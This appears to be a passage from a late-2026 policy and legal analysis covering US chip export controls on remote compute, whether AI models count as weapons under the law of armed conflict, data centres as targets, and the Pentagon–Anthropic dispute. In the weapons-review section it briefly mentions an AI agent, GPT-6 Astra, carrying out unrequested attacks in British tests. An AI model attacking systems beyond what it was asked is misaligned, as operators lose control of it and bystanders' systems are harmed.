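A government that can't keep a model from its rivals may still be able to deny them the chips to build or run one. On November 19, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put a new rule with this aim into force and simultaneously removed its control on model weights. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in third countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that chip imports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had grown far beyond what those economies would normally need.

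Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in, or with owners in, China and other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with), or about 758 Nvidia H100s at 15,832 units each. A data centre can't avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several sites that work as one.

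A limit of 758 H100s is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer buy in a year without a licence, but that many chips are still useful. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, one of the best Chinese open models of early 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 758 H100s could do that in about seven months, but they would need more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A Chinese company that stays below the limit therefore could not train at the frontier, but it could repeat a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's, though without the many experiments that precede a successful run.

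The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data centre in Malaysia starts renting more than the limit to Chinese customers, its owner needs an American licence, even if the chips arrived years ago for another purpose, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already rent more than the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. Exporters have to ask a data centre who its customers are and who owns them. If the data centre won't answer, the law presumes that the exporter knew of a violation unless the exporter can clear up the doubt.

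Separately, most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence for the chips themselves, wherever their customers are, because American officials think the chips might end up in China. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities. If the exporter reports it, Chinese companies may still rent any amount of computing power abroad for systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those used by online shops.

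The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was outside its rules, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power to regulate such rentals but has not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this is awkward for BIS, which now claims to have that power already. BIS bases its claim on treating a change in who uses a chip as a transfer of the chip, even if the chip stays where it is. This reasoning looks strongest when an exporter knows from the start what the data centre plans to do, since export licences often depend on how a buyer will use the goods. It looks weaker against a Malaysian owner who bought the chips lawfully and has never dealt with the US government.

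BIS also says that a rule from 2023 already banned exports to data centres where a Chinese company used more than half the computing power, and invites companies that broke it to report themselves. Many had read that rule differently, and National Law Review calls the new reading retroactive. In its announcement, BIS (2026) attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of a split between agencies. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, so the details may still change.

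Despite these doubts, chips are easier to control than weights. A thief who steals a chip cannot copy it. A large shipment weighs tonnes, comes from one of very few factories and needs a building with its own power supply. The seller also keeps leverage over the buyer for years, because a buyer who breaks the rules will later want newer chips, which the seller can refuse to supply.

But the new rule leaves gaps. It doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could in principle rent American chips in Virginia that it can't rent in Johor. Companies will also try to hide who owns them, and China is building its own chips.

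The record so far is mixed. Washington has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022 and has tightened the controls unevenly, as Morrison Foerster describes. Yet AISI found that the cyber lag of open models, most of which are Chinese, shrank between 2025 and mid-2026. Supporters of chip controls can reply that the controls leaked through rented data centres, or that the lag would have been even shorter without the controls. Both replies are plausible. If officials enforce the new rule, the next year or two should show whether the leak mattered.

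Chips also matter much more for training a model than for using it. AISI estimates that one attempt at its 32-step network attack costs about $46 in computing with GLM-5.2, and a gang that rents a single server could make many such attempts. Running a thousand agents at once for months, as an intelligence service might want to, takes far more computing power. Chip controls therefore mainly limit how quickly a rival state can build better models and how many copies it can run, but they do very little to stop a criminal from using a model that is already on the internet.

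## Whether a model is a weapon under the law of armed conflict

The Pentagon's technology chief was referring to capabilities when he put models such as Mythos in a category of "cyber weapons". Lawyers who apply the law of armed conflict care more about what something was built for or how it is being used. By their tests, frontier models sold commercially are not weapons, but a military can make a model part of a weapon without changing its weights.

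The main legal effect of calling a model a weapon is that lawyers have to review it before the armed forces adopt it. The rules on attacks apply whatever the attacker uses, as *Cyber Operations* (2015), a chapter of the US Department of Defense's law of war manual, explains. An army that deliberately shuts down a civilian hospital's ventilators breaks the law whether it uses a missile, a worm or a chatbot.

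### How lawyers recognise a weapon

A weapon is the part of a system that injures people or damages objects, according to *Scenario 22* in an online legal guide from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. "Means of warfare" is broader and includes the equipment around the weapon, while "methods of warfare" are ways of fighting. If a drone carries a missile, the missile is the weapon, the drone is a means of warfare, and sending drones in swarms is a method.

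Article 36 of Additional Protocol I covers weapons, means and methods of warfare, so a model that isn't a weapon may still need a review. A state that has joined the protocol must determine whether using a new weapon, means or method would be illegal in some or all circumstances. According to CCDCOE's *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, the duty begins while the state is still studying or developing it, and the review covers all the international law that binds the state. Countries outside the protocol, such as the United States, are also prohibited from using illegal weapons, but it is unsettled whether they need a formal review or just advice from a commander's lawyer.

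Reviewers first look for a specific ban, like the one on chemical weapons, but none exists for cyber weapons. They then ask whether the weapon by its nature causes unnecessary suffering or can't be aimed at military targets. A weapon passes if there is some lawful way to use it, so very few cyber weapons would fail. The Pentagon's manual gives an example of one that would: a destructive virus programmed to spread uncontrollably through civilian systems.

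The Tallinn Manual 2.0, which international experts published in 2017, is the best-known attempt to apply the law of armed conflict to hacking, though it binds no government. It defines cyber weapons as cyber means of warfare that are used, designed or intended to be used to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. A narrower definition, by the military lawyers Gary Brown and Andrew Metcalf, covers only things designed, and developed or obtained, mainly to cause such harm. An ordinary program that a soldier once used to wreck a pump might count under the first definition but not the second.

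Neither definition covers programs used only for spying. Programs that delete data are harder to classify, because most of the Tallinn experts did not think data was an "object". In their view, a program that wiped a ministry's records but left its computers working might not be a weapon.

### How the American military reviews hacking tools

The US Air Force's *The Law of War* (2018), a binding instruction, states that cyber capabilities are not weapons but requires nearly the same legal review for them, so reviewers can avoid much of the argument over what counts as a weapon. It defines a cyber capability as any program, script or device meant to deny, disrupt, degrade, destroy or manipulate an adversary's information or systems in a military operation, which includes a program that wipes records. Reviewers receive a description of the tool, its intended targets or uses, and any test or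 modelling results on its likely effects.

The instruction exempts tools for training, tools used inside the Pentagon's own networks, and tools intended solely to gain access to an adversary's computers. The access exemption matters a great deal for AI, because most of the public evidence about Mythos concerns finding flaws and gaining access. Air Force lawyers might never review a model that does only those things, however capable it is, although they would have to review a program that then uses the access to shut down a radar.

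The table applies both sets of rules to four things that could all come from one training run.

| Item | Cyber weapon under the Tallinn definition? | Air Force review? |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot on public sale | No, unless someone uses it to cause damage | No |
| Version without safeguards, for government hackers | Only if they use it, or mean to, for causing damage | Yes for disruption, no if solely for access |
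| Agent built around a model to attack networks | Yes, if its makers want it to cause damage | Yes, unless solely for access |
| Malicious code that the model wrote | Yes, if its purpose or use is to cause damage | Yes for military use, unless solely for access |

Removing a model's safeguards does little to settle whether it is a weapon, because a security firm testing a bank's network would want the same version as military hackers. If the hackers use the model only to read an enemy's email, it is a tool for spying. The same file may become a weapon when they decide to use it to wreck a power station's turbines.

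Malicious code is the easiest of the four to judge. Stuxnet was a weapon under any of these definitions, because its makers designed it to break centrifuges and it did. But a very similar exploit is not a weapon if a Glasswing partner has a model write it only to prove that a flaw is real.

An agent is harder to classify. The Air Force doesn't count launch platforms such as aircraft as weapons, so one could argue that the model is like the aircraft and the malicious code is like the bomb. That seems right for a model that writes code to order, but less so for an agent that chooses which machines to hit, because its choices affect who gets hurt. The Air Force's definition of a cyber capability includes combinations of software, so its lawyers could review the whole agent. They would have to ask whether anyone can reliably aim it, and GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks in the British tests give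 them some reason to doubt that. An agent built on Astra could still be legal if its operators were able to confine it to one network.

Armies may well use chatbots more for choosing bombing targets than for hacking. A chatbot that suggests a target doesn't cause the damage itself, but a system built to suggest targets could be a means of warfare and need a review under Article 36. Using a chatbot to summarise reports for an officer is more like using a word processor. Many uses will fall between these two, and the definitions don't make clear which of them count as means of warfare.

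### Defining weaponization by capability

These tests do little to help officials identify dangerous models early, because intentions are easy to hide and by the time someone uses a weapon it is too late. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) propose a definition that also covers capability. They consider an AI system weaponized if someone intentionally uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, or to give one side an asymmetric advantage in a conflict. A system also counts if it is immediately capable of such effects or makes them much easier to achieve.

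Gupta and Reddie want to replace computing power, which the Diffusion Rule used, as the measure of danger. They point out that Ukraine's military uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on chips roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200. A Chinese dataset called Zhousidun exists to train software that spots radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. A limit on computing power would not cover either case. Gupta and Reddie would have independent testers continually measure what systems can do, such as how quickly they find flaws and how often their exploits work, and would adjust export thresholds to the results.

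This is a good argument against relying on computing power alone, but the definition is too broad. It is based on the law of armed conflict, yet the Tallinn definition requires that someone use, design or intend a thing for harm, while this one treats any system that can generate zero-day exploits as weaponized, whatever its developer intended. Mythos Preview would therefore count even while a browser maker was using it to repair a browser. The definition would exclude large models with no credible scenario for misuse, but it is hard to imagine a frontier model without one. "Asymmetric advantage" is also broad enough to include software for logistics and intelligence analysis. An official who applied the definition literally would probably find that every leading model was weaponized, and would still have to decide which ones to restrict.

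The tests might not distinguish between the models either. One suggested source of test material, the Juliet Test Suite, is a public collection of small programs with planted flaws. Models may have seen it in training, and it is probably too easy for a model like Mythos Preview. Gupta and Reddie accept that developers can tailor models to a benchmark, and that central testing could favour whoever has the best access to the testers.

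### Reviewing a model that keeps changing

Lawyers review a missile once and can assume that every copy will behave the same way. Similarly, the Air Force does not require a new review of a hacking tool after a "minor modification", meaning a change needed to deploy, use or control the tool that leaves its intended effects the same. This is sensible for ordinary malware, where a new version may differ only in running on a newer operating system.

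It suits an AI agent much less well. Suppose lawyers approve an agent for disabling air-defence radars, and the contractor later gives it a newer model. Someone could call the change minor because the intended effect is the same, but the new model may take another route through the network and disable a civilian airport's systems on the way. Reviewers worry most about unintended effects like this, and the Air Force's definition of a minor modification doesn't mention them. The change between models can also be large, as it was from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

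An agent may also write new code during an operation, which lawyers can't review in advance. The review would instead have to cover the agent's limits, such as which networks it can reach and when it must stop and ask a person. Even then, a test on a copy of one network may be a poor guide to how the agent behaves on another.

American practice partly makes up for this, because government lawyers review each operation as well as the tool. They can stop an attack on the wrong target, but only if someone can tell them how the current version behaves. A military could keep using the version its lawyers had approved and test every replacement before switching. But if the tests took four months, the military would lose much of its lead over the open-weight models.

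### When a data centre becomes a target

If a data centre runs a model for an army at war, the enemy may be allowed to bomb it. Officials rarely mention this when they call models strategic assets.

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards, apparently by a drone that struck nearby. The attacks came a day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and disrupted banking and other online services around the Gulf. Iran said the centres supported its enemies' military and intelligence work.

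Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains the test for lawful targets in Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, which also binds states outside the protocol as customary law. An object qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or disabling it would give the attacker a definite military advantage at the time. A data centre that processes military intelligence or runs a targeting model for an army would usually meet both conditions, but one that trained the model before the war and has no present or planned military use would not. A Pentagon contract alone doesn't make a company's data centres lawful targets, because the test concerns what each building does.

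For that reason, a threat that Iran's Revolutionary Guards made on March 31 has little legal basis. According to the Asia Society, the Guards declared 18 American companies, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, "legitimate targets", partly for supporting American AI.

There is also no public evidence that the Amazon centres had any military use. Just Security notes that the Pentagon normally requires cloud companies to keep its data in the United States or on its own premises. Some military use in the Gulf is possible, because running AI nearby avoids the delay of sending data over long distances. But an attacker in doubt must generally presume that an object is civilian. Iranian state television reportedly said the strikes were meant "to identify the role" of the centres, but an attacker has to do that before striking.

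Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls the Iranian strikes likely war crimes. Just Security says too little is public for a firm judgment. SMEX, a digital rights group, holds that data centres should not be lawful targets. But it also wants governments and companies to take precautions to keep the centres from becoming lawful targets, which seems to concede that they could.

Lawyers also disagree about how closely an object must be linked to the fighting. The Pentagon's manual says an object's contribution need not be direct or proximate, while an International Law Association study group wants a proximate connection. On March 11, a strike hit a data centre in Tehran that was linked to Bank Sepah and held salary data for the Iranian army and the Revolutionary Guards. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* reports that the strike disrupted soldiers' pay. Unpaid soldiers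 may eventually fight less well, so the centre might pass the Pentagon's test but fail the stricter one.

A similar disagreement concerns buildings that serve both soldiers and civilians. Both sides agree that the whole building can become a target. The United States and Israel hold that an attacker who can't hit only the military part need not count the civilian servers inside as collateral damage. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thinks the attacker must count them, and must call off the strike if the expected civilian harm is excessive. In both disputes, the American position gives data centres less protection, even though American companies own many of them.

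Governments at war must also take whatever practical steps they can to protect their own civilians from attack. South Korea keeps sensitive defence documents in a military data centre, and Amazon makes portable ones for the Pentagon. Separating military from civilian computing is harder in ordinary cloud services, where both kinds of customer often share the same machines. An AI company short of chips also has a strong reason to serve both from one building.

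Calling a model a strategic asset wouldn't by itself make its data centre a lawful target. But planned military use counts as well as present use, and a government that reserved a centre's capacity for its armed forces would give an enemy better evidence of its plans. These rules apply only during an armed conflict. In peacetime, other rules govern whether one state may attack another.

### When engineers lose protection

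Civilians lose their protection from attack for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ICRC counts an act as direct participation only if it is likely to cause military harm or hurt protected people or property, causes the harm directly, and is meant to help one side against the other.

An engineer who trains a general model that an army later buys is too far from any harm to meet these conditions, while one who steers an agent through an enemy's air-defence network during an attack probably meets all of them. Harder cases fall in between, such as staff who refine models for identifying military targets. Hickey and colleagues, lawyers who advise companies on such risks, warn that an aggressive adversary could argue that these staff meet the conditions. The argument would be stronger if they were correcting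 the model for that night's strikes than if they were improving it for the following year.

Lawyers also disagree about when protection returns. In the ICRC's view, an engineer who helps with an attack and then goes home is generally protected again, unless they have in effect become a fighter for one side. The United States has not accepted significant parts of the ICRC's guidance, and its own approach gives less protection to people who take part repeatedly.

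Colleagues who only handle billing remain civilians, and attackers may not target them. But if they work in a building that has become a lawful target, an attack that kills them can still be legal, provided the attacker took feasible precautions and the expected civilian harm was not excessive compared with the military advantage.

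## Military and intelligence use, and who sets its terms

The Pentagon gets frontier models the way a bank does, by signing a contract with the developer, even if American officials call the models weapons. In July 2025 it awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), a briefing from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. Unlike a missile manufacturer, which has little say in how its missiles are used, an AI company can write conditions into the contract and train its model to refuse some requests. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over two such conditions.

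### What the American military uses models for

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that aimed to remove such conditions. It gave officials 180 days, until July, to put the words "any lawful use" into AI contracts. *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance*, an article in the conservative magazine The New American, quotes the strategy's call for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The strategy also accepted "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't quite do what people intend, as a smaller risk than moving too slowly.

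Anthropic put its models on classified networks in 2024 and says it was the first company to do so. According to Legis1, a site that covers Congress, Claude was the only frontier model approved for those networks when the dispute broke out. By May 1, 2026, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight companies on its classified systems, including xAI and Google but not Anthropic.

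Public information about how the military uses AI models is mostly limited to broad categories. Anthropic lists intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). "Operational planning" could mean anything from choosing a helicopter's route to formatting briefing slides. According to news reports, the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but the reports don't specify exactly what the model did. The military also used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran, according to a CNBC report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). As of April, the Congressional Research Service knew of no public evidence that the Pentagon had put any frontier model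 inside an autonomous weapon.

The main public development in hacking and cyber defence is a task force that General Joshua Rudd set up after the Mythos announcement. Rudd leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network-defence force. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which relays a Politico report, says the task force is working out how to run commercial models safely on the most secret networks. A Cyber Command officer leads the task force, and the NSA's AI Security Center supplies most of the technical expertise. Charles Moore, a former deputy head of Cyber Command, told Politico that such models were becoming essential for attack and defence.

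A developer can't monitor accounts or cut off a user when its model runs on a sealed network. It can still rely on the contract and on whatever refusals it trained into the model, and it can decline to supply the next version. The Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic was therefore less about the company monitoring soldiers' use than about what the company had agreed to and what its model would refuse.

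### Britain, Israel and China

Britain's armed forces depend partly on American technology companies. In September 2025 the Ministry of Defence signed a £400 million contract with Google Cloud for computing that is cut off from the internet. Such a system could probably keep running for a while if the supplier or the US government withdrew support, though its software would slowly become outdated. The ministry's AI rules, published in November 2024 as JSP 936, require each part of the armed forces to name a senior officer responsible for AI.

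Microsoft's dealings with Israel are the clearest case of a supplier refusing a military customer. In August 2025 The Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence service, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and in September the company cut the unit off from some of its cloud and AI services. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the recordings elsewhere by then, so the surveillance probably continued.

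Terms of use have even less effect on a model that anyone can download. Meta's licence for its open-weight Llama models banned military use, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on a Llama model. Meta said this use was unauthorised but could do nothing about it. Chinese developers also have less freedom than American ones to refuse their own government, because a 2017 law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. A Pentagon official could reasonably worry that American companies' ethical limits on military use apply only to the American side.

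### The two exceptions

By most accounts the dispute between Anthropic and officials began after the Maduro operation, when the company reportedly asked how the military had used Claude. Officials took the question as a sign that Anthropic might try to block some uses later. They asked Anthropic and other developers to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes". The January strategy would have led to the same demand anyway.

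Anthropic's ordinary usage policy forbids customers from using its models to design weapons. The company was reportedly willing to relax its rules for the Pentagon, but not to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action. The weapon is "human-supervised" if an operator can watch it and stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has chosen. The directive permits all of these if commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the weapon passes the required reviews. An officer may have exercised enough judgment by studying an area, deciding that only enemy tanks are in it, and then releasing a weapon that picks which tanks to attack. Anthropic was therefore refusing a use that Pentagon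 policy allows.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that today's models were too unreliable to control them without endangering soldiers and civilians. Because he did not object to the weapons on principle, this exception could lapse as models improve.

His objection to surveillance would not lapse in the same way. He said in a statement that existing law on domestic surveillance doesn't account for what AI makes possible, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). For example, American agencies can buy location records from data brokers without a warrant. Analysts have time to review only a few people's records, but a model could compile everyone's records into profiles, and each step might be legal.

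A Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department didn't want to do either of these things. If so, the two sides were arguing about who would decide on uses that neither planned, in case the plans changed. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, has since described a wider disagreement, telling CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. That sounds more like the company's ordinary usage policy than the two exceptions it says it asked for. Neither side has published the final offer, so the public can't tell which description fits it.

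### The label and the two lawsuits

On February 24, Hegseth gave Amodei until the end of the week to accept, according to a Brookings podcast. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally applied to firms tied to foreign adversaries. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

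The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, a small sum for Anthropic, which by May was earning at a rate of more than $47 billion a year. A ban on dealings between Anthropic and all military contractors could have cost it far more, since those contractors include the cloud companies that run its models. Anthropic puts its losses in the billions, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, though no court has confirmed the figure. The dispute also made Claude more popular, at least for a time. On February 28 it became the top free app in Apple's US App Store, while some users deleted ChatGPT because OpenAI had made a deal with the Pentagon.

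The Pentagon issued the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on March 9.

| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal supply-chain law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| First ruling | March 26: blocked the designation for the time being | April 8: left the designation in force for the time being |
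| Main ruling | August 27: struck the designation down | September 25: upheld the designation, 2–1 |
| Why the Pentagon acted, in the court's view | To punish Anthropic for speaking publicly | Because contract talks had failed |
| Result | The Pentagon may not enforce this designation or Hegseth's ban on all dealings with Anthropic | The Pentagon may remove Anthropic's products from its systems and restrict contractors' use of them in its work |

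The Washington court's first ruling and the San Francisco injunction concerned different designations. The Congressional Research Service's April paper mistakenly says the ruling undid the injunction, but the Service's October briefing treats the two separately.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. In Washington, an appeals court majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude's restrictions threatened national security, and one judge dissented (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

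Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm commentary critical of the ruling, describes the Washington majority's reasoning. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the military version of Claude after installation, but the judges thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. They also mentioned tasks the model had refused, although Anthropic had since fixed those problems. They thought the war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute, excused the Pentagon's haste.

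Much of the case depends on how to read a law covering the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that manipulation must involve malice, and the court said it need not. The wording partly supports the court, since Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list. But sabotage also implies ill will, and lawyers often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it. On the court's reading, the law could cover almost any supplier that updates its own software. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a haulage firm that won't send drivers into a war zone without protection would also be a supply-chain risk.

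On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had stretched a law about hostile foreigners to cover any government contractor. A think tank aligned with Trump urged the court to refuse, citing the company's warnings about the dangers of frontier models (Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). On November 18, the administration also asked the court to refuse, saying that the case raised no legal question of wide importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request still appears to be pending. Full courts rarely grant such requests, but the dissent and the conflicting ruling in San Francisco improve Anthropic's chances.

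### A supplier the Pentagon distrusts and a model the state wants

The administration considered Anthropic too risky to buy from while also treating its models as too dangerous for foreigners to use. The Pentagon formally labelled the company a risk in March. In May, Michael told CNBC that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" which the whole government was handling, and in June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models.

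These two judgments can be consistent, because an army may refuse to depend on a radio its maker could switch off and still not want the enemy to have that radio.

The government's own use of the models is harder to explain. The military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. The NSA was also reportedly using Mythos against Chinese networks, even though it belongs to the Defense Department, which has ordered the removal of all Anthropic products from its systems. Either the agency has an exemption or the ban has gaps. Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, but a government that really feared sabotage by a supplier would be unlikely to try to force it to deliver more.

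The Pentagon's best defence is that it couldn't replace Claude overnight, especially during a war, and that six months was a reasonable time to phase it out. That explains the continued use in March better than it explains the NSA's interest in a model released in April. On November 20, Michael said that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. Asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said it wasn't doing so for "war activities" or for anything Anthropic refused to allow, which doesn't rule out other uses.

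The supply-chain designation makes most sense as a judgment about dependence. The Pentagon didn't want to rely on a company that might say no, however good its models were. The label is a clumsy way to express this because it suggests that the product itself might be compromised.

### Voluntary testing, the accord and the federal task force

The administration has mostly used milder tools with the rest of the industry. The government's month of early access to new models comes from Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework for evaluating them with their developers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the NSA runs the testing. Companies can legally decline, but the export order of June 12 gives them good reason to take part.

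The NSA knows more about hacking than any civilian agency, which makes it a competent tester. But it also breaks into foreign networks, and a month's access to an unreleased model could help it do so. OpenAI has suggested that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could host federal testing. A civilian tester would probably reassure foreign customers more, though it might need the NSA's help with the hardest tests.

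On September 29 Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, signed the White House accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it. At the ceremony the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Anthropic signed four days after the Washington court had upheld its designation as a security risk, so the White House evidently still trusted it to police itself.

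The Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, coordinates federal policy and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists among its members the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the government's personnel director and Emil Michael. The force will recommend how to oversee AI companies while one of its members is in open conflict with one of them. Clayton also oversees the intelligence agencies, which are customers for these companies' models. The force is also supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure operators, which could slightly offset the imbalance in its membership.

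The Justice Department's matching task force focuses mainly on law enforcement. It brings the department's AI cases under one body, and prosecutors must notify it before they file charges or settle if it asks them to, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

These measures deal with how dangerous a model is and how well its maker behaves. As far as the public descriptions go, none of them limits what the armed forces may do with a model.

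### The defence bill for 2027

Congress could set such limits in the annual defence authorisation bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on June 10, and Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the AI provisions. The draft would put the "appropriate levels of human judgment" rule into law and, unlike the Pentagon's directive, define it in practical terms. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop an autonomous weapon, and the weapon would have to record how it chose its targets. The Pentagon would also have to record failures and near misses.

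The committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, rather than adopting Anthropic's view. But if every weapon needed an operator who could step in, the United States would give up weapons that nobody can stop after launch, which is close to what Anthropic wanted. The effect of such a rule would depend largely on whether "supervision" means watching each strike or being able to recall a swarm in principle. The stricter reading is less likely in practice because the Pentagon office that would test these systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

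The draft would also forbid AI from deciding to launch or detonate nuclear weapons, but would still allow it to help choose targets for them, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wanted to ban in a separate bill. The draft is vaguer than other Democratic proposals on domestic surveillance, so it would do the least about that exception, even though it is the one that most depends on new law.

None of this is law yet. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 in July, while the Senate has not taken up the committee's draft since a procedural vote failed that month. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reports that the leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a compromise in late November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of both parties also want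 to attach tighter chip controls to it. If Congress passes nothing by January 3, 2027, both bills expire. The AI provisions may well survive, because they largely follow a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee in the new Congress.

Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that a smaller bipartisan Senate bill from October would have the Pentagon set reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

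### Who should decide

Supporters of the Pentagon argue first that voters can remove a president or a member of Congress who misuses the armed forces, but not Amodei. They add that a company sees little of the secret intelligence behind an operation, so it is badly placed to judge whether the operation is justified, and that a model that refuses an order during a battle could get soldiers killed. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, a post on a conservative law blog, Eastman (2026) puts Hegseth's central point more modestly, saying that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

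That modest version is hard to dispute, but Anthropic's supporters can accept it and still object to Hegseth's response. The Pentagon was free to buy from someone else. Hegseth instead tried to stop every military contractor from dealing with Anthropic. Supporters can also say that engine makers tell air forces how far they may push an engine without being accused of threatening democracy. Anthropic's warning about autonomous weapons was likewise about the limits of its product, and the company knows better than most generals how often its model makes mistakes.

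The Pentagon can fairly reply that a contractual ban differs from an engine maker's stated limit. The air force may decide to exceed the engine's limit in an emergency and take the consequences, whereas a contractual ban would leave that decision with the company. The Pentagon's other reply, that it cannot easily buy elsewhere, is weaker than it was. In February, Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the classified networks, so Anthropic's refusal came close to a veto. Nine weeks later, the Pentagon had agreements with eight other companies.

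The executive branch mostly decides for itself what counts as "lawful" in intelligence work, often in secret, and people who never learn that an agency has watched them can't sue. This is the suppliers' best argument for setting their own terms, because a supplier may be one of the few outsiders who could notice a new kind of surveillance and object. But a company is a poor substitute for a judge, since it can change its mind when it needs a contract, and its customers would have no right of appeal.

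Both arguments support having Congress set the terms. A letter to congressional committees, quoted in Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026), said that Americans should not have to rely on a private company to defend their constitutional rights. Senator Elissa Slotkin blamed the whole clash on Congress's failure to set clear limits on AI in lethal weapons (Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026)). The case for legislation is strongest on surveillance, because that is a question about rights, and Anthropic has no special knowledge of rights. On reliability, a law would still have to leave room for the developer's advice, because models change faster than laws do.

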